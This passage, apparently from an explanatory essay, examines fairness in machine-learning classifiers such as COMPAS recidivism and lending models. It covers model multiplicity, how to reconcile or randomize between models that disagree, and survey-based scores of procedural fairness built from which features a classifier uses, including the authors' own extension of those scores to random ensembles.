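This matters more if good models often disagree. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, cite estimates that the choice of model could change the prediction for 44 percent of people in the COMPAS data with linear models, and for 69 percent with decision trees. By contrast, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that similarly accurate models can agree much more than the theoretical worst case suggests.

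Many researchers would rather reduce the disagreement between classifiers than choose one at random. The usual method is to train many models and combine their predictions, which makes the result depend less on chance differences in training. Meyer and colleagues warn that this can also hide the disagreement, making a decision harder to challenge.

A more ambitious approach is to reconcile the models. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes a procedure by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein that looks for a group of people about whom two models disagree. Suppose one model gives people in the group a 70 percent chance of repaying and the other gives them 40 percent. If half of them repaid, both models are wrong on average, and the procedure corrects one of them for that group. It repeats this until the models largely agree, and each correction can only improve accuracy.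 *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) concludes that two equally accurate models that differ substantially are evidence that a better one exists. The better model may be more complex than either original, which is a drawback for a lender that wants a simple rule. And if the reconciled model gives two applicants the same probability and there is only one loan, the lender still has to choose between them.

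Another response is for the models to abstain when they disagree and leave those cases to a person. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) recommends this for medicine and finds that it removes the measurable disagreement, but didn't test whether patients did better. Human reviewers also disagree with each other, so the applicant's result could depend on which one is on duty, much as in the courthouse lottery.

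The 2026 recidivism study suggests giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the good models assigns. This resolves every disagreement in the prisoner's favor, without a random draw. The same rule would be expensive for the lender in the eight-applicant example, who would have to accept everyone except Dina, including three people who wouldn't repay.

### What people prefer

Meyer and colleagues analyzed responses from 358 US crowdworkers (357 in their conclusion) about how to handle such disagreements. Each participant considered a system for one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumors, choosing whom to audit for tax or upgrading airline passengers. Participants read an explanation of model multiplicity and rated the system's fairness before and after learning that a second, equally good model disagreed with the first. They then chose one option from each of eight pairs of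 ways to settle the disagreement, some of which carried a small extra cost.

Deferring to a human expert won 79.5 percent of the pairings in which it appeared. Choosing the outcome at random won 27.9 percent, significantly less than every other option except always giving the bad outcome. Participants also disliked keeping the first model's decision, but usually preferred it to randomizing. Learning about the second model did not significantly change their overall fairness ratings.

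These preferences are evidence of what people would accept, which matters to a lender or hospital that needs their trust. They are weaker evidence of what is fair. Whether Broome's argument is sound doesn't depend on how many people like lotteries, and the survey didn't collect participants' reasons. It also didn't test the best case for drawing a classifier at random. Participants considered one system at a time, so their answers hardly addressed repeated rejection by many employers. The random option was to "choose the outcome randomly", which sounds like a coin toss rather than a draw between two competent judges. Participants also didn't learn whether the disagreement affected them personally.

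People may have preferred the human expert partly because they imagined someone who would listen to them and get the answer right. The 2017 paper starts from a comparison between a random model and a randomly assigned human whose colleagues might have decided differently, but the survey didn't offer that choice.

Although participants rejected chance in some other cases, many proposed randomizing airline upgrades when they could suggest their own solutions, before seeing the list of options. First-class seats are limited, and most passengers have about the same claim to one.

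## How does the argument relate to the authors' work on fair procedures?

Grgić-Hlača and her co-authors began asking the public what is fair before they wrote about random draws. In December 2016, six months before *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, they presented *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* at a symposium on machine learning and the law in Barcelona. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and the same two colleagues wrote both papers. They published a fuller version of the earlier paper in 2018.

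The authors argue that existing measures of *outcome fairness*, which concerns who gets which decision or which errors, omit how chances are spread within a group (2017) and *procedural fairness*, which concerns how a decision maker reaches a decision (2016). They measure procedural fairness by which features a classifier uses.

### Scoring a classifier by its features

On this measure, a person considers a classifier fair only if she thinks it fair to use every one of its features. The classifier's score is the share of people who do:

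score(*F*) = (people who approve of every feature in *F*) / (people asked)

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples asks ten people what information it may fairly use. Eight approve of income, seven approve of missed payments, and six approve of both. The income rule scores 0.8, the payments rule scores 0.7, and the strict rule, which uses both features, scores 0.6. Adding a feature can never raise a rule's score, and the score can't exceed the share of people who approve of its least popular feature.

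People may change their minds about a feature when they learn what it does, so the authors defined two variants. If a feature makes the classifier more accurate, the accuracy variant counts the people who would approve of it given that it does. If a feature widens the gap between groups, the disparity variant counts only the people who would approve of it despite that.

For the 2016 paper, the authors asked 100 US crowdworkers about nine features for predicting whether a defendant would offend again. The features came from the public records on defendants scored by COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. The table shows the percentage of crowdworkers who judged each feature fair to use.

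| Feature | With no further information | If it makes Black people more likely than white people to be rated high risk | If it makes the estimate more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95 | 83 | 93 |
| Description of the charge | 86 | 71 | 92 |
| Degree of the charge | 85 | 69 | 91 |
| Juvenile felonies | 74 | 61 | 80 |
| Juvenile misdemeanors | 65 | 53 | 71 |
| Other juvenile offences | 63 | 52 | 69 |
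| Age | 44 | 32 | 61 |
| Gender | 26 | 24 | 55 |
| Race | 21 | 17 | 42 |

Most respondents approved of using age and gender if it improved accuracy, but most did not approve of using race even then. The sample was poorly suited to the question about racial disparity, since only 16 of the 100 workers were non-white, three of them Black.

The authors then trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible sets of features. The most accurate one was right 68.1 percent of the time but had a procedural fairness score of only 0.12. It used six features, including age, gender and race. If approval of each feature were independent of the others, fewer than 1 percent of people would have approved of all six, so people who accept race as a feature tend to accept the other five too.

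The fairest classifier that used any features used only prior offences. It scored 0.95 for fairness and was 63.0 percent accurate. A classifier with no features, which gives everyone the same prediction, was 55.6 percent accurate, so this one widely accepted feature provided about 60 percent of the possible gain in accuracy.

### What the 2018 version added

For *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), the same authors collected 200 judgments of each feature and added a second dataset, on people New York police stopped in 2011. The task was to predict whether a person was carrying an illegal weapon from 30 features, such as a suspicious bulge, the time of day and the person's build.

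Thirty features allow more than a billion combinations, too many to train a classifier on each. The authors found that each added feature reduces approval less if the classifier already uses many others, because some of the people who would object to the new feature have already rejected the classifier. Fast approximate algorithms can exploit this pattern to avoid trying every combination. The authors compared these algorithms with an exhaustive search on all nine COMPAS features and the 16 most informative police features, and the approximate answers were very close to the best ones.

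The search also showed that relaxing the fairness requirement can remove features from the best set as well as add them. On the COMPAS data, the first feature to enter was the number of prior offences, which raised accuracy sharply. The charge and juvenile felonies then added a little. Once the designer accepted a score of about 0.45, the best choice was to drop those extra features and combine prior offences with age, which raised accuracy sharply again.

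On both datasets, classifiers with high procedural fairness also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain that the features people approved of happened to carry little information about race, and they don't expect the relationship to hold in general. The similar error rates may also be partly due to how little information these classifiers use. A classifier with no features makes the same prediction for everyone, so it has no gap in error rates, and removing features moves a classifier in that direction.

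### Fair procedures with unequal results

In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this relationship with a measure that needs no survey. They matched similar people from two groups, calculated how much each feature contributed to each person's prediction, and tested whether these contributions differed between the groups. A score near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference.

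They trained neural networks on seven datasets, with and without a penalty for treating similar people's features differently. On average, the penalty raised the procedural score from 0.158 to 0.917 and reduced the gap in acceptance rates from 0.191 to 0.122, while accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. On the COMPAS data, however, the gap between Black defendants and others grew slightly, from 0.239 to 0.261, even though the procedural score rose from 0.619 to 0.982.

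Even a classifier that weighs prior offences identically for everyone will rate one group as riskier if its members have more recorded offences. When Wang and colleagues removed such differences between groups from their data, classifiers with a fair process had gaps of at most 0.053.

They also made the two sources of inequality offset each other. Starting with data that favored one group, they gave a simple model an increasing preference for the other group. The gap shrank at first, then grew again. This resembles the cancellation in the 2017 ensemble, except that here a biased classifier offsets biased data instead of another biased classifier.

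In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to scoring a classifier by its features at all, because a classifier may have access to race and hardly use it. Their ordinary COMPAS model had access to race, so it could score no more than 0.21 by the 2016 survey, yet they found no clear preference for either group in how it reached its predictions. They add that surveys are expensive, hard to repeat for each new task and likely to give different answers in different populations. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) similarly warns that people's opinions of features may bring in hidden prejudice.

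The point about unused features is good, although a test on 100 matched pairs can miss a real difference. But the alternative measure compares groups, so a classifier could pass it while penalizing every defendant whose parents had been arrested, as long as the penalty was the same for Black and white defendants. Many people would still think it unfair to judge anyone by a parent's record.

### Why people object to a feature

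In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people in the United States to find the reasons for such objections. The participants were 196 crowdworkers and 380 people from a sample chosen to resemble the general population. They rated how fair it would be to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire in bail decisions.

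They also rated eight properties of each feature:

- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether it can be assessed reliably
- whether it is private
- whether a person can choose to change it
- whether it can cause someone to breach bail
- whether using it can create a vicious cycle
- whether using it can harm groups protected by law
- whether belonging to such a group can cause it

Ninety-five percent of the crowdworkers thought it fair to use the current charge, but far fewer thought it fair to use the criminal records of family and friends (26 percent) or education and behavior at school (21 percent). Majorities judged five of the ten features unfair, but race and gender were not among the five.

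A simple statistical model then predicted whether a person would call a feature fair from that person's ratings of the eight properties. It was right for 88 percent of the crowdworkers' answers and 87 percent of the other sample's. Always guessing "fair" would have been right for about 57 percent of the crowdworkers' answers. Relevance had the largest effect, with each extra point on its seven-point scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" judgment by about 2.5. The two properties concerning protected groups had no significant effect once the model included the others.

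One model worked for most participants, so Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mainly about the features themselves, especially about what causes what. They hope better evidence could settle some of those disagreements.

That hope depends on people rating a feature's properties independently of whether they think using it is fair. Someone who dislikes a feature may call it irrelevant for that reason, and the model would then be predicting a judgment from a restatement of it. The researchers ran a survey without the fairness question and got similar property ratings overall. This suggests that asking the question didn't distort the ratings much, but participants could have judged fairness without being asked.

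A more recent survey also suggests that people's beliefs about what causes a disparity affect how fair they think it is. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, recruited largely through technical and university networks, to rate cancer-prediction models. When separate models for two racial groups differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer for a joint model to keep that difference than to remove it. They were less accepting of the difference when they attributed it to unbalanced data.

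### Whose judgments count

A score based on public approval also depends on who is asked. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) asked 329 people in the United States about eight of the COMPAS features. Conservatives generally rated the use of these features as fairer than liberals did. Each step toward the conservative end of a five-point political scale added 0.24 points to the average rating on a seven-point scale, or nearly one point between the extremes.

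People across the political spectrum still ranked the features in almost the same order. A more conservative panel would therefore tend to give every classifier a higher score, but would probably agree with a liberal panel about which feature to remove first.

Participants who had attended a bail hearing gave lower ratings to the use of juvenile felonies and misdemeanors, by about 0.8 and 0.7 points. This finding is much less secure than the political pattern. Only about 48 participants had attended a hearing, and the analysis covered 80 combinations of features and personal characteristics, so one result this strong could easily occur by chance. Neither result shows that politics or experience causes the difference in judgment.

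In their work on fair procedures, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues use "diversity" to describe the people who oversee algorithms. They recommend including people with different political views and people with direct experience of the decisions. In the 2017 paper, diversity means differences between classifiers, so a politically diverse board could still approve a single classifier for everyone.

### Scoring a random ensemble

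The ensemble paper is about which classifier is applied to a person, while the work on procedures is about what information that classifier may use. None of these papers combines the two, so the calculations below extend the authors' measure and are not their results.

One option is a *joint score*, the share of people who approve of every feature that any member of the ensemble uses. It can't exceed the lowest member's score, because anyone who approves of all the ensemble's features approves of that member's features. It can be lower than every member's score. If the lender chooses at random between only the income rule, which scores 0.8, and the payments rule, which scores 0.7, the joint score is 0.6, because only six of the ten people approve of both features.

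The joint score does not depend on how often each member decides. A classifier that uses race lowers the score by the same amount whether the system draws that classifier in one case in a thousand or in half of all cases. An *average score* accounts for this frequency by weighting each member's score by its probability *p*(*j*). For an even draw between the lender's two rules, the average score is 0.75, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the public would approve of the classifier that a randomly chosen applicant gets.

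The choice between the two scores matters a great deal for the COMPAS classifiers from 2016:

| System | Accuracy (%) | Joint score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences only | 63.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Most accurate classifier | 68.1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Even draw between them | 65.6 | 0.12 | 0.535 |

By the joint score, the draw is pointless because it is no fairer than the most accurate classifier and is right less often. By the average score, it is a compromise, and perhaps a better one than any single classifier, since a single classifier can't score above 0.44 if it uses age. But half the defendants would face a classifier that only 12 percent of people consider fair. The average describes the system before the draw, and a defendant who objects afterward will care about the classifier she was assigned.

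Mixing classifiers can even out group rates because one classifier's preference for women can cancel another's preference for men. It can't make procedures fairer in the same way with either score, since public approval of one classifier doesn't cancel objections to another. Even the average score can't exceed that of the best member.

The difference is clear in the 2017 example, where one classifier accepts only women and the other only men. Gender is the only feature, and 26 percent of the 2016 respondents thought it fair to use, so the joint score and the average score are both 0.26, even though the ensemble satisfies equality of treatment. The number is only an illustration, because the respondents were judging the use of gender to predict reoffending.

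The fair coin that could replace this ensemble would score 1 because it uses no features. Unlike measures of people's chances, the feature-based measure therefore supports the complaint of a woman the lender refused because of her gender.

The coin's perfect score also shows a weakness in the measure. In the survey by Meyer and colleagues, people rarely wanted to settle disagreements between models at random, so they evidently care about more than which features a system uses. Someone might approve of every feature in an ensemble and still object that two defendants with the same record faced different rules. Grgić-Hlača and her colleagues can't tell from their surveys how common that objection is, because they asked about features and not about random assignment.

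Strict limits on features would also make an ensemble less diverse. In the 2016 survey, the number of prior offences was the only feature that more than 90 percent of respondents approved of without further information. A court that required that level of approval could still build several classifiers, but any sensible ones would rank defendants by that number. Choosing among them at random would then affect little more than the cut-off.
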